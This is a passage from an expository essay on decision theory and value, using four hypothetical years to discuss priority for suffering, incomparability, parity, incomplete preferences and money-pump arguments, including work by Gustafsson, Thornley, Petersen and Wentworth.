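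An argument with the same structure applies to achievement:

1. Enough mild discomfort outweighs any given achievement.
2. An hour of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort.
3. So an hour of unbearable suffering outweighs any achievement.

An agent whose objective is a weighted sum accepts the first premise, since enough small amounts of suffering will outweigh any achievement. It rejects the second, because enough small amounts will also outweigh an hour of agony. The disagreement is therefore about how to weigh pains against each other, which comes before weighing them against achievement.

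### Why one utility function is not enough

Both kinds of priority give complete and transitive rankings. For any two years, the agent first compares the suffering that has priority and then, if that is equal, compares the rest. But a problem arises with gambles. If an agent with absolute priority compares gambles by their expected suffering, and uses expected achievement only to break ties, its preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not Continuity.

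This agent ranks Quiet between Quiet-plus and Expedition, so Continuity requires some gamble between Quiet-plus and Expedition to be exactly as good as Quiet. Any chance of Expedition, even one in a billion, raises the expected suffering above Quiet's 1 point and makes the gamble worse than Quiet. With no chance of Expedition, the agent gets Quiet-plus for certain, which is better than Quiet. No probability makes the two equally good, so the ranking violates Continuity. Threshold priority violates it in the same way with Expedition-plus, Expedition and Ordeal.

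The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a ranking of this kind can be impossible to represent with a utility function, even without gambles. Suppose that suffering can take any value on a continuous scale, and that some function gives every possible year a number that matches its place under absolute priority. At each level of suffering, compare a year with no achievement and a year with one point of achievement. The second year gets a higher number, so there is a gap between the two numbers, and every such gap contains a fraction. Gaps for different levels of suffering can't overlap, because both years with less suffering must get higher numbers than both years with more. So each level of suffering would have its own fraction. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

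An agent can avoid this by giving each year two numbers and comparing the second only when the first is tied. If it only has to rank the four years, a single function is enough, because a weighted sum with any w above 1.3 gives the same order as absolute priority. So an agent can hold achievement as a final value and give suffering priority without contradicting itself, and objections to that priority have to be about the choices it leads to.

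### The argument from small steps

The Center for Reducing Suffering asks what justifies the usual assumption that enough good can always make up for something bad in the same life. Ord gives a reason to accept it, based on a sequence of pains from a pinprick to extreme agony, each barely worse than the one before. If no single step makes a pain infinitely worse, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinprick. For example, if there are 100 steps and each pain is at most twice as bad as the one before, the agony is at most about 10³⁰ times as bad as the pinprick. Some achievement can make up for a pinprick. So if there is no limit to how much value achievement can add, some achievement can make up for the agony.

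Ord makes a similar argument about the number of people in pain. A defender of threshold priority must say that some barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely worse, that one more pinprick does, or that the value weighed against the suffering has an upper limit. Ord finds all three claims unintuitive. He also distrusts the intuition behind the threshold when it concerns huge numbers, because we find it hard to feel differently about the suffering of a million people and that of a billion.

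Crisp avoids large numbers by starting from a single hour of torture. In reply to the sequence, he argues that torture is agonising, a quality that the pain of a hangnail lacks. He thinks we can know this without finding the exact voltage at which torture becomes agonising, just as we can know that one person is bald and another is not without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary.

This is a good reply to the claim that a distinction with a blurred edge can't be real. But very little depends on whether a man with a few hairs counts as bald, while an agent with threshold priority would give up any achievement to stay on the right side of the line. If the agent draws a sharp line, a tiny change in voltage that crosses it matters more than everything the agent could achieve. If it leaves the line blurred, it may have no settled preference about cases near the edge, which would make its ranking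 incomplete.

Crisp also considers the problem that the hour could be split into 3,600 separate seconds spread across a very long and happy life. Refusing such a life because of an occasional terrible second looks like a mistake. Crisp answers that people may be underestimating what the seconds add up to, and that torture includes dread, humiliation and despair, which we can understand only as part of a longer episode. The second answer is stronger, but it means the threshold can't depend only on the intensity of pain at each moment.

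Stuart Rachels (1998) would block the argument earlier, because he uses long periods of pain as a counterexample to the transitivity of "better than". If "better than" isn't transitive, each step might be an acceptable trade even though the whole sequence is not. Mogensen says he can't take giving up transitivity seriously, and an agent that gave it up would face the same money pump as the academic with three job offers.

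Defenders of priority can also object to an implication of rejecting it. If every pain is finitely bad and pains add up without limit, enough pinpricks are worse than torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that giving priority to extreme suffering avoids having to choose torture over many minor pains. It also objects that under classical utilitarianism, which weighs pleasure and pain equally, enough tiny pleasures could justify torture.

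Other replies to Ord concern his essay more broadly. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without citing published work that challenges them. Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique* accuses Ord of misrepresenting both negative utilitarianism and Popper. These criticisms may be fair, but they don't show which of Ord's three options to accept.

### The argument from small risks

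Every year carries some chance of unbearable suffering, even a quiet year at home. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 in Quiet and very slightly higher in Quiet-plus, because the extra project requires one more drive into town. An agent with threshold priority that compares expected amounts must choose Quiet. It would do the same if the project were a cure for cancer and the agent cared about the cure only as an achievement. Achievement can decide a choice only when the expected amounts of unbearable suffering are exactly equal, which almost never happens, so the agent still values achievement for its own sake but rarely acts on that value.

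Mogensen credits Michael Huemer with the general objection that views of this kind lead to absurdity when outcomes are uncertain. Ignoring very small chances, the obvious repair, still lets an agent accept many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose the agent ignores any chance of unbearable suffering below 1 in 1,000. It will then accept a risk of 1 in 1,001 for a modest achievement. If it accepts a thousand such independent risks, its chance of avoiding unbearable suffering is (1000/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It therefore has about a 63% chance of the outcome that it would give up any achievement to avoid.

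The agent could apply its limit to the total risk over its whole life. But the chance of at least one episode of unbearable pain in a lifetime is probably well above 1 in 1,000 already, so the agent could never ignore a further risk, and achievement would again have almost no effect on its choices. A higher limit would only postpone the problem, and would let the agent take larger risks for trivial gains until it reached the limit.

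A very large but finite weight avoids this. If an hour of torture subtracts a million points, a one-in-a-billion chance of it lowers the expected total by 0.001 points, and half a point of achievement outweighs the risk. However, this agent would also accept the certainty of that torture in return for more than a million points of achievement, which Crisp's judgement about torture rules out.

Ord's third option does better. Suppose each further success adds less than the one before, so that an agent's achievements can never total more than 20 points, while an hour of torture subtracts 1,000. No achievement could then make up for a certain hour of torture, but a one-in-a-million chance of it lowers expected value by only 0.001 points. The agent would also refuse most of the thousand risks of 1 in 1,001, since each lowers expected value by about one point and the agent has at most 20 to gain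 in total. The agent has a single utility function and satisfies all four axioms.

A ceiling is also easier to accept for the achievements in one life than for the happiness of a whole world, which was Ord's subject. But mild pains still add up. If an hour of hangnail pain subtracts 0.01 points, more than 2,000 hours of it would outweigh anything the agent could achieve, and more than 100,000 hours would be worse than the hour of torture. Anyone who can't accept that must either limit how bad mild pain can be in total, or adopt a threshold and answer the argument from small risks.

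## When neither option is better and they are not equal

Both a constant weight on suffering and absolute priority imply that, for any two years, either one is better or they are equally good. Yet someone who thinks hard about Expedition and Quiet may find that neither year seems better and that it seems wrong to call them equally good. If both impressions are correct, the two years are incomparable.

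### What incomparability is not

When two things are equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. A person offered two identical £10 notes has no reason to prefer either, but will take whichever comes with a free penny. When two options are incomparable, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Incomparability is also different from ignorance, since one of two sealed envelopes may contain more money even if nobody knows which.

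Incomparability is also different from the lack of a cardinal scale, which measures differences in a common unit, such as degrees. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) points out that one option can be better than another without any such unit. For example, an agent that gives suffering absolute priority ranks Quiet above Expedition but may be unable to say by how much. Chang reserves the word "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is obviously longer.

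Chang adds that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect. Expedition is better than Quiet in achievement and worse in suffering. Neither comparison is hard, but it is unclear how the two compare overall.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that doesn't seem right either. Applied to the four years, the argument is:

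1. Neither Expedition nor Quiet is better than the other.
2. Expedition-plus is better than Expedition.
3. Expedition-plus is not better than Quiet.
4. If Expedition and Quiet were equally good, anything better than Expedition would also be better than Quiet.
5. So neither Expedition nor Quiet is better, and they are not equally good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in the 1950s and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

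An agent with a weight of exactly 1.2 would reject the third premise, because half a point of achievement breaks its tie between Expedition and Quiet. But people torn between two such different years don't usually seem to be in a tie of this kind. If they were, one small extra success on either side would settle the choice. It is harder to tell whether the half-point really leaves the choice open or only seems to.

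### An agent that accepts a range of weights

Suppose an agent rejects any weight on suffering below 1 or above 1.5, but finds every weight in between acceptable. It prefers one year to another only when all those weights agree. The formula A − w × S gives these scores at the two ends of the range:

| Option | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expedition-plus | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Expedition | 4 | 1 |
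| Quiet-plus | 3.5 | 3 |
| Quiet | 3 | 2.5 |

We only need to check the lowest and highest values of w, because the difference between two years' scores changes at a steady rate as w rises. If one year scores higher at both values, it also scores higher at every value in between.

The agent prefers each plus version to the plain one. Expedition scores 4 to Quiet's 3 at one end of the range and 1 to Quiet's 2.5 at the other, so the agent prefers neither. This is a preference gap rather than indifference. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer Expedition-plus to Quiet, but Expedition-plus also scores higher than Quiet at one end and lower at the other.

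Suppose we vary Expedition's achievement and keep its suffering at 6. The agent prefers Quiet when Expedition brings 9 points of achievement or fewer, prefers Expedition when it brings 11.5 or more, and has no preference in between. The agent can therefore compare achievement with suffering when the difference is large enough. The range without a preference would be narrower if Expedition involved less suffering or the agent accepted fewer weights.

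The arithmetic doesn't tell us why an agent should accept a whole range of weights. Philosophers have given four explanations of cases like this.

### Whether one year is better and we don't know which

Perhaps there is one correct weight and the agent doesn't know it. If the correct weight is 1.35, Quiet scores 2.65, Expedition-plus 2.4 and Expedition 1.9. Quiet is then better than both journeys, and the first premise of the small-improvement argument is false. But an agent that knows only that the weight is between 1 and 1.5 can't tell whether Quiet is better, and the choice will seem just as hard as if the years were incomparable.

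This explanation needs only the familiar relations of better, worse and equal. Some philosophers also think that language supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that, for any comparative, it is a fact of logic that one thing has at least as much of the quality as the other. By this argument, either Expedition is at least as good as Quiet, or Quiet is at least as good as Expedition.

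The main difficulty is saying what the agent doesn't know. It knows how much achievement and suffering each year contains, so it can only be ignorant of the correct weight between them. Someone who thinks values exist independently of what anyone cares about can believe in a correct weight that nobody has found. But if the weight reflects how much the agent itself cares about achievement and suffering, this is harder to believe, because nothing obvious would make 1.35 correct when the agent is just as comfortable with 1.3. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which two poets and a novelist compete for a prize, and thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts.

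### Whether "better" is vague

John Broome thinks these cases are like borderline cases of baldness, which counting hairs can't settle. On his view, it may be neither true nor false that Expedition is better than Quiet.

Elson (2014) explains in *Heaps and Chains* how this could happen when several features matter and acceptable ways of weighing them favour different options. On this view, each weight from 1 to 1.5 is an acceptable way to make "better" precise. Each makes one year better or the two years equal, so one of the standard relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. The small-improvement argument then fails, because its first and third premises are not true. This view is also simpler than one that adds incomparability, because we already need vagueness to explain words like "bald".

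Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose that Expedition and Quiet are incomparable, and improve Expedition gradually until it is clearly better than Quiet. If "better" is vague, there should be borderline cases along the way, where it is false that Quiet is better than Expedition but not false that Expedition is better than Quiet. Broome thinks this imbalance is enough to make Expedition better, which he calls the collapsing principle. But if Expedition is better, the case wasn't borderline, so the zone of incomparability would need a sharp edge. Broome finds it more plausible that the whole zone is vague.

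Critics have published many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. One might say that the improved journey is closer to being better than Quiet without actually being better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we should be cautious about rejecting incomparability based on Broome's argument.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, objects to the vagueness view itself. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But she thinks that if we decided to call Expedition "better", there would still be a question about how it compares with Quiet. Defenders of the vagueness view can reply that much more depends on how we use "better" than on how we use "bald", so it is no surprise that a decision about the word doesn't seem to settle the question.

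### Whether the years are truly incomparable

Raz accepts the comparison as it appears, holding that it is simply false that either career is better or that they are equally good. One attraction of this view is that it doesn't require a hidden fact about which career is better, or a special account of the word "better".

Raz also argues that some relationships depend on a belief in incomparability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because refusing to rank companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more, since people who chose the money would then be acting against reason.

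Chang replies that if friendship and money were incomparable, people would refuse to exchange them in either direction, yet people who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay to have one. This looks more like a very strong preference for friendship than incomparability. Raz's argument also doesn't extend easily to achievement and suffering, because an explorer who weighs reaching the pole against frostbite shows no lack of commitment to achievement or to avoiding suffering. The case for incomparability between Expedition and Quiet therefore has to rest on the small-improvement argument.

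Critics can point out that some choices between achievement and suffering are easy. A journey that brought half a point more achievement than Quiet but five more points of suffering would clearly be worse. Raz's defenders can accept this, as the agent with a range of weights does, but must then say where comparability stops.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang uses this problem to argue for a fourth relation, parity. She agrees that in some hard cases neither option is better and they are not equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She calls two things incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and have to call equally good things incomparable. Chang thinks that people who recognise only better, worse and equal make the same mistake by overlooking parity.

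Chang's main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, but the argument also works with the four years. Suppose a journey called Washout has 4.5 points of achievement and 6 of suffering. It is clearly worse than Quiet, and therefore comparable with it. Adding half a point of achievement eleven times turns Washout into Expedition. Chang holds that when two comparable options are very different in kind, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable. So every journey in the chain, including Expedition, is comparable with Quiet. But the small-improvement argument has ruled out better, worse and equal, so Expedition and Quiet must be related in some other way, which Chang calls being on a par.

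Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, replies that small steps can change what a comparison involves. Washout's advantage in achievement is so slight that we can ignore it and judge by suffering alone. Expedition's advantage is too large to ignore, so we have to weigh achievement against suffering. Someone who thinks the two can't always be weighed against each other can therefore accept that the first pair is comparable and deny that the last pair is.

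For the agent that accepts weights from 1 to 1.5, Chang's principle fails at a particular step. The agent prefers Quiet to a journey with 9 points of achievement, but has no preference once the journey has 9.5. Elson thinks vagueness explains why it may seem incredible that comparability could end so abruptly, and compares the chaining argument with a familiar fallacy. A person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never seems to make anyone rich, but it doesn't follow that a person with £1 million isn't rich.

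Chang anticipates this comparison and argues that the hard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that "comparable" may have borderline cases of its own. Expedition could be definitely incomparable with Quiet, and Washout definitely comparable with it, with a blurred boundary between the two. Each step from Washout to Expedition would then seem to preserve comparability, even though the whole series does not. If "comparable" is precise instead, a believer in incomparability will say that one of the steps crosses the boundary. Chang's principle contradicts this but gives them no reason to agree.

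Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also suspects that the principle begs the question, and adds that it would rule out almost all incomparability. This seems right, since a long enough series of small changes will usually make one option clearly worse than the other. The chaining argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to accept its conclusion.

Even if the argument worked, it would not tell us what parity is. Chang compares it to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and that distance favours neither city. Two options on a par likewise differ in value without the difference favouring either. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance belongs to a pair of cities, while goodness belongs to each option separately. If the options differ in the kind of value they have, not the amount, parity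 sounds like incomparability again.

Carlson instead defines parity using only "better than", without claiming that anything satisfies the definition. He also makes explicit that if one option is on a par with a second, and the second with a third, the first need not be on a par with the third. For example, Expedition could be on a par with Quiet, and Quiet with Expedition-plus, even though Expedition-plus is better than Expedition.

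Wlodek Rabinowicz has a more intuitive proposal. One option is better than another if it would be unreasonable not to prefer it, and two are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. Suppose that every weight from 1 to 1.5 is reasonable. A person with a weight of 1 prefers Expedition, a person with a weight of 1.5 prefers Quiet, and neither is mistaken. So the years are on a par in this sense, and we don't need the chaining argument to show it. Johan Gustafsson has questioned this approach because he thinks that if Chang's argument works for values, a similar argument should establish a fourth kind of preference.

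Rabinowicz's proposal concerns which preferences are reasonable. Under it, an agent may have settled on a weight of 1 and have no gap. An agent that hasn't settled on a weight still needs some way to represent what it wants, whichever explanation of the hard cases is correct.

### Objectives with several utility functions

Decision theorists had doubts about completeness from the start. As McCarthy and colleagues note, von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) wrote that all the expected-utility axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real people, but he thought completeness was hard to accept even as a standard for rational ones. Some choices are too complex for a person to have an honest opinion about them, and others are so hypothetical that the person will never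 face them. A person may also have only rough preferences. For example, Aumann saw nothing irrational in someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and has the opposite preference when the chances are reversed, but is unwilling to name an exact point at which the cocoa and the lottery are equal.

The agent that accepts weights from 1 to 1.5 has preferences of this sort. Suppose it can choose either Quiet or a gamble between two journeys. Both journeys have 6 points of suffering, but the better one has 12 points of achievement and the other has 8. At a weight of 1, the gamble is as good as Quiet when the chance of the better journey is 25%. At a weight of 1.5, that chance has to be 87.5%. The agent therefore prefers Quiet up to 25%, prefers the gamble from 87.5% upwards, and has no preference in between. No chance makes the two equal,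 so the agent violates Continuity as well as Completeness, at least if Continuity requires an exact tie.

A weaker form of Continuity requires only that preferences survive in the limit. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the matching lottery in another, and both sequences approach limits, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved what follows when an agent's preferences satisfy this condition along with Transitivity and Independence. There is then a set of utility functions such that

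p is at least as good as q if and only if p has at least as high an expected utility as q on every function in the set,

where p and q are any two lotteries. The converse also holds, so any agent that requires agreement among a set of continuous utility functions satisfies these axioms. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones.

Geometry helps to explain why one utility function isn't enough when preferences are incomplete. Independence means that if shifting probability from some outcomes to others improves one lottery, the same shift improves any lottery where it is possible. We can therefore treat each acceptable shift as a direction. Together these directions form a cone, and the continuity condition ensures that the cone includes its edges. A set of flat boundaries, each corresponding to one utility function, is enough to define such a cone. If the agent's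 preferences are complete, the cone contains every shift or its reverse. It then fills half the space and has only one boundary, so a single utility function is enough; this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

If an agent accepts every weight from w = 1 to w = 1.5, the changes in achievement and suffering it finds acceptable form a wedge whose two edges correspond to those two weights. The two weights alone give the same preferences as the whole range. For example, the function with a weight of 1.2 is 60% of the function for 1 plus 40% of the function for 1.5, so whenever both of those functions rank one option above another, it does too. Dubra and colleagues also prove that the set of functions is unique, except that such mixtures can be added or removed and each function's zero and unit can be chosen freely.

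The theorem allows functions that aren't weighted sums, such as A × (10 − S), which multiplies achievement by freedom from suffering. A set of functions can therefore represent an agent that is unsure how its values combine, as well as one that is unsure how much weight to give them.

Aumann had used a single function with a weaker link to preferences. Whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't always indicate a preference. A − 1.25 × S is such a function for the agent with a range of weights. It gives Quiet 2.75 and Expedition 2.5, although the agent has no preference between them. Someone who knew only this function couldn't tell which differences in score reflected preferences and which reflected gaps. A full set of functions keeps this information, so an agent with gaps can have an exactly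 defined objective, whether or not having gaps is rational.

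## Whether preference gaps make an agent exploitable or inconsistent

The agent that accepts every weight from 1 to 1.5 has no preference between Expedition-plus and Quiet, or between Quiet and Expedition. Suppose it holds Expedition-plus and someone offers it Quiet in exchange. It doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept. Later the same person offers it Expedition for Quiet, and it may accept that too. If it makes both trades, it loses half a point of achievement and ends up worse off by its own standards, even though it never swapped an option for one it liked less.

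### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The academic with three job offers preferred to accept at every step. The agent with preference gaps might lose, but it could just as well refuse the second offer and keep Quiet. The trader would then have swapped Quiet for Expedition-plus and gained nothing for free. Gustafsson grants in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit anyone. But he thinks it is irrational to knowingly end up with Expedition when one could have kept Expedition-plus without giving anything up, and he asks which of the two swaps was the mistake.

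Gustafsson argues that the agent's mistake was giving up Expedition-plus for Quiet. The later swap of Quiet for Expedition can't have been the mistake, because by then Expedition-plus was gone and the agent had no preference between the two years that were left. The first swap was a mistake even if the agent would have kept Quiet, since whether a choice is rational shouldn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. He concludes that a rational agent takes precautions by not giving up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

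An agent that takes precautions keeps Expedition-plus and avoids the loss. However, Gustafsson has a different series of offers in which precaution itself causes a loss. To run it with the four years, we need one more journey, Expedition-minus, with 9.75 points of achievement and 6 of suffering. It is slightly worse than Expedition, and the agent has no preference between it and either Quiet year. The agent holds Expedition-plus and knows that a trader will offer these years in exchange, one at a time, until it accepts one:

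1. Expedition
2. Expedition-minus
3. Quiet-plus
4. Quiet

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, Quiet. If it gets that far, it might take Quiet or keep Expedition-plus, since it prefers neither. Refusing Quiet-plus could therefore leave it with Quiet, which is worse, but not with anything it prefers to Quiet-plus, so it would take Quiet-plus. When offered Expedition-minus, it would then be choosing between Expedition-minus and Quiet-plus, and might take either. Refusing Expedition could therefore leave it with Expedition-minus, which is worse, but not with anything it prefers to Expedition. So, as a precaution, it accepts Expedition at once, although it could have kept Expedition-plus by refusing all four offers.

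Gustafsson concludes that if gaps lead a rational agent into this loss, rational preferences have no gaps. He doesn't think this is too demanding for limited minds. Aumann objected that nobody has an honest opinion about every pair of options, but Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compares them. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and Completeness likewise requires only a method for ranking any two options.

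The precaution is the weak point. An agent that never looked ahead would have refused Expedition because it already held something better. The cautious agent loses half a point only because it doesn't trust itself to refuse three more offers, even though refusing them wouldn't go against any of its preferences.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley thinks an agent with preference gaps can give itself grounds for that trust by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. He was answering a claim common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be open to exploitation.

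Under this policy, an agent that has given up Expedition-plus for Quiet won't then take Expedition. It keeps Quiet, which violates none of its preferences because it had no preference between Quiet and Expedition. The policy also protects the agent in the series of four offers. An agent that has refused Expedition won't take Expedition-minus, and one that has refused Quiet-plus won't take Quiet, so refusing Expedition will leave it with either Quiet-plus or Expedition-plus. It doesn't prefer Expedition to either of these, and it prefers Expedition-plus to Expedition, so it refuses Expedition.

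Thornley argues that the policy can never force an agent to pass over something it prefers, provided that the agent's preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because the agent likes B less than A. If the agent likes C even less than B, then by transitivity it also likes C less than A. An agent that foresaw this choice would therefore have kept A.

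Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume complete preferences. If the argument for Completeness fails, an agent with preference gaps can resist those arguments too.

Thornley's policy makes an agent's choices depend on its history. Two agents could have the same preferences and both face a choice between Quiet and Expedition, though the first gave up Expedition-plus earlier and the second never had the chance to take it. The policy requires the first to choose Quiet and allows the second to choose either. Gustafsson thinks the same choices must be rational for both, because only the options still open should guide a choice, not a chance already missed. He also thinks a tie-breaking rule doesn't make it rational to give up Expedition-plus, even for an agent that is certain it will follow the rule and keep Quiet, because breaking the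 rule later wouldn't be irrational.

But sunk costs are a problem when they lead people to choose something they like less, as when someone sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. Thornley's policy never does this, because it settles only choices that the agent's preferences leave open, and something has to settle those. Gustafsson can still object that the preferences permit a loss, even if an agent with a good policy avoids it. This objection is much weaker than the one against the academic, who could avoid losing money only by acting against a preference.

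Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against preference gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, also considers the money pump for Transitivity more serious than the one for Completeness.

### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) states a precise rule of this kind and proves what it guarantees. At each step, the agent starts with the plans it now finds acceptable and rules out any that was worse than another such plan it could have followed earlier. It may pick any plan that remains.

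Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses that they merely allow. If the preferences contain no cycle in which the agent strictly prefers one option to the next, even an agent that never looks ahead is safe from forced losses, at least when it faces no uncertainty. The rule about earlier plans also protects agents from losses that their preferences merely allow, whether they pick an acceptable plan afresh at each step or reason backwards from their own predicted choices. This protection also holds under uncertainty, though for agents that plan afresh at each step Petersen assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Agents that choose a plan at the start and stick to it are safe by construction.

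John Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that such an agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For example, once it has given up Expedition-plus for Quiet, it will refuse Expedition every time, just like an agent that prefers Quiet.

Petersen replies that an agent didn't necessarily have to do what it did. If a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it doesn't follow that it preferred the hay or that going to the water would have been wrong.

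Petersen also proves that this process has limits when the agent meets options it hadn't foreseen. Suppose we can sort all the options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group and no two from different groups. Then the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The four years form two groups, the Expedition years and the Quiet years, so the agent stays free to choose between Expedition-plus and Quiet-plus however many swaps it faces. But larger sets of options often can't be sorted this way. For example, Washout, the journey with 4.5 points of achievement and 6 of suffering, is worse than both Quiet and Expedition, so it would have to be in the same group as each of them. But Quiet and Expedition can't be in the same group, because the agent can't compare them.

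### A committee with vetoes

We can also model an agent with preference gaps as a committee. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) proposed that this works for any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Each member has its own utility function and vetoes any change that would lower its utility. For the agent with a range of weights, two members are enough, one with a weight of 1 on suffering and one with a weight of 1.5.

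If this committee holds Expedition-plus, the member with a weight of 1 vetoes a swap for Quiet because it would lower that member's score from 4.5 to 3. If the committee holds Quiet, the member with a weight of 1.5 vetoes a swap for Expedition because it would lower that member's score from 2.5 to 1. The money pump therefore never begins. The committee keeps whichever option it has, whereas an indifferent agent would switch back and forth between two options as long as switching was free.

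By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about whether this is good enough. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members would gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose the committee has an even chance of starting with Expedition or with Quiet. If it starts with Expedition, someone will offer it Quiet, and if it starts with Quiet, someone will offer it Expedition-plus. One member or the other would veto each swap, so the committee would keep what it started with. If the members waive both vetoes, the committee still has an even chance of ending up with Quiet, but otherwise it gets Expedition-plus instead of Expedition. Both members come out ahead:

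| Member | Expected score with vetoes | Expected score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Weight of 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

The deal needs adjusting if the committee is three times as likely to start with Quiet as with Expedition. Without vetoes, it would usually swap Quiet for Expedition-plus, which would be bad for the member with a weight of 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If that member waives its veto with a probability of one-third, the chance of ending up with Quiet stays at three-quarters, and the remaining quarter again goes to Expedition-plus instead of Expedition.

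With both vetoes gone, the committee chooses Quiet over Expedition and Expedition-plus over Quiet, just as an agent with a single weight between 1.2 and 1.3 would. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is available whenever one option is better than another and the agent can't compare either of them with a third. If the members keep making such deals, the committee ends up acting on one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell also list weaknesses in their argument. The members may disagree about which offers are likely to come, and the value of holding an option can change as time runs out or news arrives. It is also odd for members to think ahead when they make contracts but not when they trade.

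Thornley blames the committee's loss on the veto rule, not on the preference gaps. An agent that plans ahead can compare refusing both swaps with accepting both. Accepting both scores higher at every weight from 1 to 1.5, so the agent prefers it without needing a preference between Expedition and Quiet.

This seems right about what the agent prefers, but Wentworth and Lorell have a point about how it will behave. By the fungibility theorem, any unbeaten plan maximises some weighted sum of the values, so an agent with gaps that plans well will act, within the plan, as if it had a single weighting. It can still choose among several such plans, and it can weigh the values differently in choices the plan doesn't cover.

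### Hare's puzzle about improved prizes

So far the agent has known which year each option would bring. Caspar Hare found a further problem that arises when it doesn't know. Suppose it must choose between two gambles on a single toss of a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Expedition | Quiet |
| Improved | Quiet-plus | Expedition-plus |

However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the prizes the two gambles would bring. On heads it compares Quiet-plus with Expedition, and on tails Expedition-plus with Quiet, which suggests it may take either gamble. But Improved gives the same chances as Plain of slightly better years. If we switched Improved's prizes, so that heads brought Expedition-plus and tails brought Quiet-plus, Improved would beat Plain on either side. It is hard to see why it should matter which side brings which prize.

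Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents the puzzle as a conflict between four principles. An agent with gaps of this sort can't satisfy all of them:

- **Neutrality:** the agent is indifferent between gambles that give the same prizes with the same probabilities.
- **Strict Dominance:** the agent prefers a gamble that gives a better prize however things turn out.
- **Sensitivity to Sweetening:** if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it prefers X to Z.
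- **Never Worse:** if one gamble never gives a worse prize than another, rationality doesn't require the agent to prefer the other.

Ralf Bader rejects Never Worse. He compares gambles by stochastic dominance, which considers, for each prize, how likely each gamble is to give something at least as good. Improved and Plain each have a 50% chance of giving something at least as good as Expedition, and the same is true for Quiet. But Improved also has a 50% chance of giving something at least as good as Expedition-plus, while Plain has no chance. Since Improved is at least as likely as Plain to match or beat every prize, and more likely for some, the agent should prefer Improved.

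Miriam Schoenfield defends a principle similar to Never Worse, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Schoenfield thinks that people care about getting valuable things, and that a theory requires more than this if it requires an agent to prefer Improved when the agent knows that Improved won't bring it a better year.

This is appealing, but it is hard to build into a general way of ranking gambles. Suppose an agent prefers a gamble whenever it gives a better prize in some case and a worse prize in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that its preferences can then go in a circle. With three equally likely cases and three of the years, their example looks like this:

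| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Expedition-plus | Quiet | Expedition |
| East | Expedition | Expedition-plus | Quiet |
| South | Quiet | Expedition | Expedition-plus |

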